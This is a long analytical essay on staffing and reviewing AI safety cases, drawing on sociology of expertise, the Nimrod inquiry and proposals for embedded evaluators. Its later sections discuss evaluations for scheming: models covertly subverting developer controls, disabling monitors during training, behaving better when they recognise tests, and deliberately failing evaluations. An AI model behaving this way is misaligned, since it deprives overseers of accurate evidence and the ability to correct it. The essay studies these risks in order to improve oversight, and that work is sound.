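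The top claim works as a boundary object should, because all three colleagues can approve it and each gets something they need from it. The engineer reads it as a summary of the rows below and thinks mainly about the success rate. The policy lead takes "unacceptable" to mean "at or above the threshold in our safety framework", so for her the claim settles whether the company owes the public stronger safeguards. The lawyer reads it as a statement that the company will make to customers and regulators on a particular date. He asks who decides what is unacceptable and which documents the company could produce if someone challenged the claim.

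### Linking basic science to governance

In 2024, a group of AI safety researchers proposed using safety cases in this way across the field. Applied scientists would build safety cases using tests of current models, basic scientists would take research questions from them, and lawmakers would treat them as a standard they could write into law. The researchers rely on Galison's account of radar, and they hope the groups could cooperate before they shared a language.

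They compare AI with nuclear power. The American nuclear regulator expects the designers of a new reactor to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and it publishes detailed guidance on the calculation. Designers can make this calculation because they understand the physics of a reactor. AI has no comparable science, so the authors think nobody can yet write a sound safety case for a very advanced system. They want the gaps in attempted safety cases to guide research, much as practical problems in public health guided Louis Pasteur's work on microbes.

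The small case shows how this might work. If the engineers run the same test again, they still won't know whether the model failed on purpose. They need a better theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour, or a way to read the model's intentions from its internal workings. A basic researcher could spend years on that question without knowing anything about the company's release policy. The proposal is less useful to the people who write the assessment, because it uses "governance" to mean lawmakers and regulators and leaves out the company's own lawyers, who have to decide next week whether the sentence can be released.

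### When colleagues agree only on the wording

Suppose that a month after release, a researcher gets the model to take over a well-defended network once in 40 tries. The engineer isn't surprised and thinks the claim still holds, because a success rate of 2.5% is well below the bound of 4.9%. The policy lead thinks the claim is now false, because the company's threshold was whether the model could do this at all. The lawyer wants to know whether the company still believes its statement and whether it has to correct it. They had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on what would make it false, and they hadn't noticed because the word "unacceptable" was vague.

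Galison acknowledges that nothing in such local coordination guarantees progress towards the truth. The physicists in his examples could tolerate their disagreements because experiments kept correcting them. In the 1960s, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote two textbooks on the same theory of particles, one mainly for experimenters and one for theorists. A Greek letter that stands for the wave function of a single particle in the first book stands in the second for something that creates and destroys particles at every point in space. Although the books picture the world very differently, readers of either can calculate how electrons scatter and test the answer by experiment.

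A shared object can reveal a mistake that neither group could have found by studying the other's methods. Galison describes a clash in about 1990 between mathematicians and physicists who had both counted curves of a certain kind on a surface. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. Neither side understood how the other had reached its number, but both could see that the numbers differed. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'.

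Specialists can use most of the words in an AI assessment differently without the conflict becoming obvious. In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025), Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues compare what four disciplines mean by "trust". Computer scientists tend to break it into measurable properties. Sociologists study it as a way for people to act when they can't know enough. The philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI system but can't properly trust it, since it has no will and can't betray anyone. In European law, trust is a condition for a working market. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues want to keep the word as a boundary concept that helps the disciplines talk, but they also warn that its ambiguity makes AI systems harder to assess and govern. Both points seem right, though they are in tension. A computer scientist and a lawyer could both approve a sentence about trustworthy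 AI without realizing that they disagree about what it means.

"Safe enough" is closer to "trust" than to a count of curves. Radar operators also found out quickly whether their equipment worked, whereas a company may wait years to learn whether its judgement about a rare catastrophe was sound. An assessment team therefore has to write the document so that conflicts between its specialists' interpretations come to light. The 4.9% figure is a good place to do this, because a policy lead who had planned to say "cannot" would see at once that the engineers were making a weaker claim.

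### Does structure expose the gaps?

Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders spot weaknesses in a risk assessment. The small case supports this claim. In an ordinary summary, "We found no evidence that it can" would have hidden the lack of support for the last claim, but the table makes it easy to see. If the three colleagues had also written down a defeater for the top claim, such as "someone succeeds once", they would have had their dispute before release. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

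The structure helps only if authors follow it, and some safety specialists think AI researchers don't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The three work at the University of York, two of them on the safety of AI systems and Morgan also in the law school. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety cases that was in use for about three quarters of British military aircraft by 2014. In this notation, a piece of evidence is only a pointer to data, and the author has to supply the reasoning that leads from the data to a claim.

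They found a published template for cyberattack cases that skips this step. The template places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument between them. Doing the same in the small case would mean deleting the last three rows and drawing a line from the 60 failures straight to the top claim. The diagram would look tidier, and the empty cell would be gone. A reviewer who trusted the format might be worse off than one who read a plain paragraph, because the boxes and lines would suggest that somebody had checked the reasoning.

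Feakins and colleagues object even more strongly to the timing. Most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model, and they typically rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Aircraft makers base their safety cases on decisions made throughout a plane's design, rather than on the fact that it didn't crash in tests, and they keep the case up to date until the plane retires. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a formality that approves a decision already made. The phrase comes from the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

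Their alternative starts with a list of hazards and tracks each one from the system's design to its retirement. If the hazard is that a model could help someone with weapons, they begin with the dangerous knowledge in its training data, which a developer can't remove completely. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further protections because that training is imperfect, and records what risk remains. A named risk owner has to accept that risk or pay for more work. In Britain, the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The engineer and the lawyer still have to use judgement, but this test is more definite than asking whether a risk is "unacceptable".

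An earlier start would also change how the three groups cooperate. If policy staff and lawyers first see the case after all 60 attempts, they can only argue about wording. If they see the plan before the attempts begin, the policy lead can point out that the threshold concerns even one success, and the engineers can tell her that no practical number of attempts will rule one out.

The criticism is persuasive because AI researchers have justified safety cases largely by their record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record offers little support to anyone who uses the name without the methods. They fairly acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. Their own example is flawed, though. Its top goal is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which is as absolute as the policy analyst's "cannot", and none of the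 supporting evidence could establish it. They also accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work on systems as unpredictable as large AI models.

Feakins and colleagues leave open who should decide which hazards belong in the case. They ask, for example, whether a badly specified goal in an AI system counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. The small case contains a similar choice. Its author wrote about a model that takes over a network from start to finish, which left out a model that helps a skilled criminal do the job in a day instead of a month. All four rows could be complete and correct without anyone noticing this omission. To catch it, a reader would need to know how real attacks work and what the company had promised to prevent.

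## The view that some staff must learn each other's fields

Few readers know both how real attacks work and what the company has promised, because engineers usually know about the attacks and policy staff about the promises. On one view, an assessment team therefore needs some people who have learned enough of a colleague's field to argue with that colleague about it. Since the early 2000s, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University have studied what such learning involves and how to tell whether someone has done it.

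### Judging work you can't do

Collins and Evans distinguish interactional expertise, which lets people discuss a field's work, from contributory expertise, which lets them do it. The engineer who designs the 60 network attacks has contributory expertise. A policy lead has interactional expertise if they couldn't write the attack code but can follow the engineers' argument about how to score the attacks and sometimes win it.

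Collins and Evans (2015) explain in *Expertise Revisited I* that the idea depends on separating language from practice. There could be no language of tennis if nobody played, but one person can learn that language just by talking to players for long enough. They claim that this person can understand tennis as well as a player does for making technical judgements, while still being unable to play. The language includes much more than vocabulary, since people who talk about their work also pass on tacit knowledge, the things members of a field know but don't write down.

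Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that science already depends on people who understand work they don't do themselves. Reviewers, for example, have seldom practised the exact methods they review. When Collins watched committees make technical decisions about physics projects, the members discussed the results of calculations and experiments without doing any in the room.

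Collins uses himself as his main example. He began interviewing physicists who study gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he attended most of their conferences for about ten years. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that a machine a hundred times longer would be a hundred times more sensitive. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration planned for the big machines, which needed more light. It hadn't. Barish agreed that the change could add noise, though he expected this to be hard work rather than a fundamental problem.

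Collins had taken his general case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, so he didn't find the weakness on his own. But he understood it well enough to answer a reply that would have stumped most outsiders. Somebody needed to ask much the same question about the version of the network test that the engineers ran with the customer filters on.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the parlour game from which Alan Turing developed his test of machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs and answers naturally, and one who pretends to belong. The pretender passes if judges can't tell them apart.

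In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues tried the imitation game with colour blindness and perfect pitch. They expected colour-blind people to pass as colour-seeing more easily than the reverse, because colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while most people who see colours rarely hear much about colour blindness. By the same reasoning, people with perfect pitch, who can name a note on hearing it, should be good at pretending that they can't. As predicted, judges couldn't tell pretenders who had long been immersed in the other group's talk from real members, but they could tell when pretenders lacked that immersion. In a later experiment, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, and sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time.

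Before the experiment with blind people, Collins had tried to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven said they couldn't tell which was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

None of the nine judges identified Collins, but nine is a small sample. By the formula for the network test, no correct identifications in nine tries is consistent with a true rate of up to 28%. All nine judges also read the same answers, and the organisers had banned mathematical questions and removed obvious signs of personal style. Collins showed that he could discuss the physics convincingly without being able to do the calculations, which is impressive, but the test didn't cover everything a physicist knows.

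*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more informative repeat in 2015. Collins answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from one, if it seemed to come from someone who didn't know the field, to four, if it seemed to come from someone who did, so the highest possible total was 32.

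| Who answered | Average score from gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Average score from other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Other physicists, same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The specialists rated the other physicists barely above the social scientists, even though those physicists worked down the corridor and went to talks on the subject. A technical degree may therefore help less with an AI assessment than people expect. A machine-learning engineer from another team could find a hacking test nearly as hard to judge as a policy analyst would.

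The last column is more worrying because the two social scientists with no background gave everyone between 17 and 20 points, so they couldn't tell who knew the subject. With two markers this is only suggestive, but an executive who can't follow a test might also find good and bad explanations equally convincing.

By 2015 Collins had been seeing less of the physicists for about ten years, and his knowledge had begun to fade. He marked down their answers to a question about why a detector might be put underground, sure that they were wrong. His own explanation had been right a decade earlier, but physicists in the field had since changed their minds. He reckoned that he could repair most such gaps with a short conversation, but he hadn't known about this one.

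Collins found it harder to recover his sense of whom to believe. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose early results most physicists had rejected, published a paper that looked respectable. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. An outsider searching the journals could not have known that. When the detectors picked up their first real signal in September 2015, Collins saved the emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew roughly 20 of them. He thought he would have known about 40 a few years before.

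### What talk might leave out

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, held that people become experts through bodily practice, and that computers without bodies would never have human-like intelligence. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She was severely disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently about a world she had hardly been able to touch. Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could build her understanding of the world from that. Collins thinks they thereby concede most of his point, because if so little of a body is enough, she must have learned nearly everything else from conversation.

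In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) also complain that Collins puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. Companies could make the same mistake, since somebody can attend meetings about AI risk for years without learning to judge a test of hacking ability.

Rodrigo Ribeiro wrote his doctorate under Collins and Evans, helped run the 2006 experiments and later studied how novices learn to work in mining. He and his co-author Lima distinguish people who only talk about a practice, people who also get close enough to see it, and people who do it themselves. They argue that these groups understand the practice to different depths. They also say there is "not a single example" of anyone gaining interactional expertise from talk alone; Collins himself had visited the detectors.

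Collins and Evans (2016) reply in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that seeing the work speeds up learning but isn't necessary. Their best evidence comes from the game with blind players. A sighted judge asked how precisely a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line. A blind player answered that players aren't usually parallel with the line, and that even a line judge would miss a one-millimetre gap. The blind players had lost their sight in early childhood, not at birth, but this one probably learned little about line calls before then.

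They also describe a detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise, which many physicists blamed on stray light bouncing off the inside of a long metal tube. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because knocking the tube didn't affect the output. Collins later told this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, and changed Sanders's mind. Sanders hadn't knocked the tube, and Collins can't remember whether he had knocked it himself.

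This is good evidence that people can pass on physical knowledge in words. But Sanders was already running a similar project, so he could see at once what the knock ruled out. A newcomer might have learned nothing from the same sentence. The example better supports the claim that experts can spare each other a trip than the claim that a beginner can do without practice.

Goddiksen makes a different criticism in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finding the distinction useful but the definitions inconsistent and vague. Collins and Evans accept that people can have interactional expertise to different degrees, but they object to Goddiksen's willingness to count what people learn in classrooms, because students miss the tacit knowledge that researchers pick up from one another. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte defend Collins and Evans on this point in *Bringing tacit knowledge back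 to contributory and interactional expertise*. If they are right, a lawyer who takes a short course on AI testing will learn about testing as teachers present it, which may differ from how engineers discuss it among themselves.

Collins and Evans suggest asking anyone who claims this kind of expertise how long they have spent talking with the specialists. They also suggest asking whether the person could pass an imitation game, where they would fail if not, and whether they can tell without an explanation which publications the specialists take seriously. A further question is whether the standard would ever exclude anyone, which seems a useful check on a company that describes all its policy staff as technical.

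Even long contact may not be enough. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people to describe crossing a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to be in the other group. Judges then decided which accounts of crossing blind were real. The judges included 46 blind people, 136 sighted people with little contact with the blind, and 39 sighted specialists who had helped blind people with mobility for an average of 13 years.

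Arsal and colleagues scored the judges' ability to tell real accounts from fake ones on a scale where zero means guessing. Blind judges scored 0.94, the specialists 0.68 and the other sighted judges 0.44. Judges with those scores and no leaning towards either answer would be right about 68%, 63% and 59% of the time. The specialists' lead over the other sighted judges wasn't statistically significant, so their 13 years of professional contact may have made no difference to this task.

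The study's design may have hidden some of the judges' expertise. They couldn't ask questions, and the real accounts averaged 338 words against 184 for the fakes, so anyone could have done better than chance by choosing the longer ones. Arsal and colleagues still take their results as evidence that people can learn another group's tacit knowledge through immersion. The specialists' results suggest that an employer should check what someone has learned rather than rely on their years of experience.

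### A policy lead looks at a failed test

Suppose the policy lead has talked with the test engineers nearly every day for two years but has never run a test. If Collins is right, she may be able to judge whether 60 failures are convincing, because she knows which tests the engineers distrust and which engineer tends to give up on a model too early. If Ribeiro and Lima are right, she will still miss things in the logs. For example, the testing software might cut off the output of every command, so the model couldn't see what it had done. Someone who had never watched that happen could conclude that the model was bad at hacking.

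The company doesn't need to settle this dispute. Collins and Evans themselves say that a researcher who can work alongside the people being studied would be a fool not to. Few outsiders can help build a gravitational-wave detector, but an engineer and a policy lead can run ten attempts together in an afternoon.

It is harder to decide what she may do with her judgement. Collins didn't think that arguing well with Barish entitled him to share in the decision, because Barish had to act on it and take responsibility. But he imagined an exception. If gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines, outsiders who understood the physics could press the physicists to spell out doubts they had reasonably set aside when only physics was at stake. Collins and Evans add that the possible deaths shouldn't change the physicists' view of whether they had detected the waves, only how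 they present the uncertainty to whoever makes the decision.

This division of labour is sensible for an assessment. The policy lead shouldn't ask the engineers to replace the 4.9% upper bound with a figure that suits the framework better. She can insist that the executives see the bound, and she can tell them how many attempts customers are likely to make.

### Confidence at a distance

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives another reason to bring policy staff closer to the tests. In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, he argued that the people who made the guidance systems had doubts because they knew the weaknesses. Opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons also had doubts. The most confident people supported the missiles but had not helped establish how accurate they were. MacKenzie drew this as a dip in a curve of uncertainty, which he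 called the certainty trough.

Executives, policy staff and lawyers at an AI company are likely to be in the trough. They rely on the tests and want the company to do well, but most of them haven't watched a test go wrong. In the network example, the policy analyst wrote "cannot". However, MacKenzie's curve is a sketch rather than a measurement, and engineers can also grow attached to a test they designed. A company could easily check for the trough by asking everyone involved in an assessment to write down, privately, how likely they think the model is to succeed if someone tries harder. If the people furthest from the tests give the lowest numbers, they need to spend more time with the engineers before they approve anything.

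In a 2010 article, John Downer, who studies how societies regulate complex technology, argued that American aviation regulators can't fully assess a modern airliner themselves, because it is too complex and the manufacturer's engineers know far more about it. The regulators instead assess the people who make it, and leave much of the technical checking to engineers the manufacturer employs. Downer thinks stricter officials couldn't simply end this arrangement, because it results from the technology's complexity.

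A chief executive with a 186-page risk report is in a similar position and has to ask whether its authors are careful and honest. That is reasonable, but learning to judge people also takes time. As his expertise faded, Collins missed this ability most, and he thought it would take years to rebuild. An executive who hasn't put in that time may trust whoever sounds most confident, and if MacKenzie is right, that person may not have been involved in the tests.

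### Five French expert panels

Two French public research institutes, INSERM for health and INRA for agriculture, have given non-specialists a central part in writing technical reports. When a public authority asks about a difficult subject, the institute brings together a panel of scientists from several disciplines to review the research. Managers on its staff help choose the scientists, run the meetings and write much of the summary, although they do no research on the subject themselves. Seven managers and three lead scientists gave interviews about their work, which included five reports published between 2007 and 2011 on stress at work, drug use, diet, fruit and vegetables, and pain in animals. A questionnaire was answered by 46 of the 119 panel members.

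The panels met two obstacles. First, the disciplines used words and evidence differently. Members of the stress panel disagreed about how to define the risks they were studying, and members of the fruit and vegetable panel disagreed about how much evidence it takes to conclude that something has an effect. Second, some scientists were reluctant to take a public position and kept quiet, because they feared political reactions or wanted to stay out of controversies.

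Either obstacle can produce the same vague sentence. An engineer might write "results were mixed" because the team disagrees about how to score a partial success, or because a blunter sentence could end up in a newspaper. The team could settle the scoring dispute by looking at the logs, but it would need a manager's support to publish the blunter sentence. Someone who understands the test is more likely to recognize which problem led to the vague wording.

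To bring disagreements into the open, the managers asked each scientist to present the strengths and weaknesses of the research in one field and let the others object. They also asked why a scientist had left out a rival theory, and for some chapters they chose one reader from a nearby discipline and another from a distant one. They found that scientists readily criticised a summary written by a manager, partly because the managers had less prestige than the scientists. A policy lead who drafts the summary of a risk report might get franker corrections than a senior engineer would.

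The managers' methods couldn't make up for a badly chosen panel. The institute first filled the animal pain panel mostly with livestock scientists. Research from the cognitive sciences arrived late, and the panel had to rush its conclusions just as the real debate was starting. Some methods were better at producing agreement than accuracy. When one scientist wanted to resign after eighteen months, a manager warned that people would wonder why the objection had come so late. Treating an engineer that way could hide an objection the board needs to hear. When other methods failed, the managers printed both interpretations, which seems much better.

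The managers' experience doesn't fully match Collins and Evans's theory, which calls for long immersion in one field. The managers moved between subjects and learned largely by running panels and making mistakes. According to a colleague, the experts took control of one manager's first panel. Nearly all the managers had science degrees, which helped. But nobody tested them with an imitation game, and most of the evidence that their methods worked comes from the managers themselves. They clearly learned to keep specialists talking, but it is less certain that they could judge the science as well as a specialist.

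### Four ways to staff an assessment

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociology paper, maps who works with whom on AI safety publications and finds that people with hybrid credentials, who cross professional boundaries, connect universities with companies. It also examines job advertisements, in which employers describe the people they want while much about the work is still undecided. According to the paper, this ambiguity is productive because it lets universities, companies, non-profits and governments work together.

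Ambiguous job titles make it harder to hire for an assessment team. All Tech Is Human's *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs* covers 847 advertisements for work in AI ethics, responsible AI and AI safety, and warns that these roles can mean very different things to different employers. A job title therefore gives little idea whether a candidate can read a test log. Hybrid credentials can also mislead. A computer scientist who has worked at both a university and a company may know no more law than any other computer scientist.

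One way to staff an assessment is to hire someone trained in both fields, such as a lawyer who used to test network security. She would notice that "well-defended" needs a technical definition before the company can safely publish it. But such people are hard to find, and their knowledge of the field they left will go out of date, as Collins's did. Colleagues may also defer to such a person on both subjects, so nobody checks her work on either.

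Paired authors avoid some of these problems. An engineer and a policy analyst write each important claim together, and neither can change it alone. Both stay up to date because they still work in their own fields. They would have to argue about a word like "cannot" while the engineer could still run more attempts. But they may instead divide the page between them and accept each other's sentences out of politeness, so each needs enough interactional expertise to challenge what the other writes.

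A company can build that expertise through staff exchanges. An analyst who spends three months on the test team will hear the engineers talk and do some of the work, which should satisfy both Collins and Ribeiro. Three months is very short by Collins's standards, and methods of testing AI change quickly, so regular short visits afterwards are probably more useful than one long stay. Engineers should also spend time with the policy team. An engineer who had helped answer a regulator's letter would understand why the policy team cares whether a threshold refers to a single success or a success rate.

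Asking lawyers to attend test reviews requires the fewest resources and the least learning. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes a lower standard than interactional expertise for social scientists and humanists who spend time in laboratories. Under that standard, they need to know enough to ask questions that make the scientists think about the ethical and social side of their work as they do it. A lawyer could reach a similar standard fairly soon. She might ask "Did any attempt get part of the way?" and bring out the two partial successes in the network test before anyone had written a summary. But she wouldn't be qualified to decide whether the engineers were right to score them as failures.

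Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements at an AI company. If a company could use only one, paired authorship looks like the best choice, because the company doesn't have to find a rare person and neither author has to rely on old knowledge. Test reviews would be easy to add, since the engineers presumably hold them anyway and would only need to invite the lawyer.

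## The view that authors should not judge their own assessment

Paired authors can catch each other's mistakes, but both want to keep what they have written. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, considers this a basic weakness of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence the same way. Someone trying to show that it is unsafe would look in different places. She would rather have engineers look for ways a system can fail than write arguments that it is safe.

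Psychologists call this tendency confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three. A student who suspected "add two each time" might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and grow more confident. But any three increasing numbers fitted, which the student could have discovered by trying a set that broke the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 10. Only six of the 29 were right the first time they announced an answer, even though they had no professional stake in the result.

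An engineer who thinks the model in the network example can't break in has little reason to make attempt 61 very different from the first 60. A reviewer whose job is to show that it can would start with the two partial successes in the internal memo, work out what stopped the model each time, and give it what it lacked. She couldn't add her attempts to the 60 and recalculate the 4.9% bound, because she would have chosen conditions that make success likely, but a single success would disprove the claim that the model cannot break in.

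The tester would also be biased. If she gets credit only for finding danger, she may present a break-in that took ten hints as one any thief could repeat. Someone who did neither the writing nor the testing should therefore weigh the two accounts.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British patrol aircraft developed from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had most likely caught fire on a very hot air duct near one of the tanks, and that the design had been dangerous for decades.

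The Ministry of Defence's existing safety case for the aircraft should have exposed this danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on it between 2001 and 2005. A project team at the ministry ordered the safety case and had to approve it. The same team paid QinetiQ, a company formed from the ministry's old research agency, to act as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had finished dealing with them, and about 30% "unclassified", meaning nobody had rated the risk. Some hazards, including the fire hazard from the hot duct, were both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately kept the number of unfinished hazards from its customer.

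QinetiQ's staff could have asked at those meetings how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ supported the approval without its staff having read the reports, and the ministry's project team signed without having read them carefully. The project team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the duct fire "tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

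QinetiQ, a separate company with its own engineers, was formally the ministry's independent check, but it never settled what it was supposed to check. Its customer was the project team, which wanted the job finished. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". The project team also failed to properly appoint the independent safety adviser who should have audited the case. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An outsider who shared that assumption had little reason to open the reports, just as the authors had little reason to finish them.

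Suppose an assessment's authors miss one serious flaw in five. If a reviewer also misses one in five, for unrelated reasons, only 4% of flaws get past both. A reviewer who shares the authors' assumptions and sees only their documents might miss four in five of the flaws they missed, so 16% would get through. If the reviewer signs without reading, the figure stays at 20%, even though the assessment now carries two signatures.

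Haddon-Cave wanted people who knew the aircraft, rather than outsiders, to write safety cases, under the less comforting name "risk cases". He also wanted a regulator independent of the people who bought and flew the aircraft, and the ministry created one, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. Separating writing from judging in this way is more practical than asking insiders to be neutral about their own work.

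Nimrod is only one case, and people study it because it went so badly. It doesn't show how often an independent reviewer improves a safety case. But the duct hazard was already on the list, so to find it a reviewer would have needed only to read the document and have a reason to object.

### Four kinds of reviewer

A company can get some separation without hiring anyone by assigning a few of its own engineers to attack a colleague's assessment. They already know the systems and can read the logs the same afternoon, but they also hold the company's shares and depend on the same executives for promotion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's staff commenters do part of this job, although neither company has specifically asked them to prove that a model is unsafe.

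An outsider who reviews finished documents has less to lose by objecting, but usually sees only what the authors chose to include. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of that August 2026 report. A careful reader can find bad reasoning from a report alone, as METR did in May 2026 when it accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. However, readers could not learn from the report about two partial successes that its authors had left out.

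An embedded evaluator works among the company's staff and can search the logs, ask the engineer what happened in a particular attempt, and request another run. The company can end the arrangement unless a contract or law prevents it.

When the law requires a company to be audited, the company usually still pays and often still chooses the firm, but it can't decide to go without an audit. American law also bars senior audit staff from taking a top finance job at a client within a year, and makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before a bank they examined can pay them. The weakness of a statutory audit is that the auditor checks only what the law specifies. Illinois, for instance, will require large AI developers to be audited every year for compliance with its rules, which is a narrow check like the procedural review Anthropic already pays for.

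The reviewer with the most authority may not have the most knowledge. An employee on a challenge team probably understands a test better than an auditor does, but the auditor is much harder to ignore. Most of the proposals of autumn 2026 are meant to give outsiders an employee's knowledge first and authority later.

### Seven questions about embedded evaluators

The most detailed of these proposals is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI and its collaborators. It points out that outsiders have mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. These testers can't see how a company uses the model in its own research or whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm. The paper lists seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before they start.

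| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents inside the company; limits on what those agents can do; whether models are aligned | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Technical systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; a flexible one; continuously | Continuously |
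| When do they assess? | When the company asks; at intervals; after an event; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
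| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

Several of the answers would have made a difference in the Nimrod case. QinetiQ would have known its task in advance, and its staff could have taken concerns to someone other than the customer who wanted a signature. Charnock and colleagues also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt, report on its progress, and give a reason whenever it refuses a request for information. A refusal with a reason is informative, so readers should learn if a company won't let an evaluator see the log of attempt 37.

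The authors take seriously the companies' worry that an evaluator who sits in the office may overhear trade secrets and later work for a competitor. Banks and nuclear plants have managed similar problems with escorts, company-owned laptops and waiting periods before a new job. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, for example, work in a lockable room at the bank and have read-only access to its systems. The authors also make the reasonable point that an evaluator with a waiting period may be less of a risk than an employee who can join a competitor directly.

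They are less convincing about embarrassment. They accept that voluntary assessment can punish the more responsible company, because inviting scrutiny carries risks that refusing it avoids. To reassure companies, they mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. But a company would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad. Readers would then see only the assessments that went well, and could conclude very little from them.

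### Testing the developer's own claims

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposes a narrower plan in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Developers would state specific safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or falsify them. The plan concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer didn't intend.

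Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. These are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to during use inside the company, and that somebody would detect it if the model reasoned about trying.

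An evaluator could refute each of these claims with the right evidence. For the claim about training, she might look for a training task in which the model scored higher by switching off a monitor. She would need to see the training data and how it was scored, which is one reason Apollo Research wants access before a model is finished. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives other reasons: a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better.

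The claims also depend on one another. Logs that show no attempts are evidence that the model never tried anything only if the monitors would have caught an attempt. An evaluator who found that the monitors missed half of all planted attempts would therefore weaken the claim about internal use, even without finding a real attempt. The word "never" also has the same problem as the policy analyst's "cannot".

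When OpenAI adopted the four claims for a pilot in November, it changed the one about tests. Apollo Research had written that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency toward subversion, whereas OpenAI wrote that they "do not elicit subversion". OpenAI's version is a weaker claim and easier to check. It describes what happened in the tests and leaves others to infer whether the model has the tendency.

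In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that developers' claims are ready for this treatment. She argues that most are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company has published a set covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

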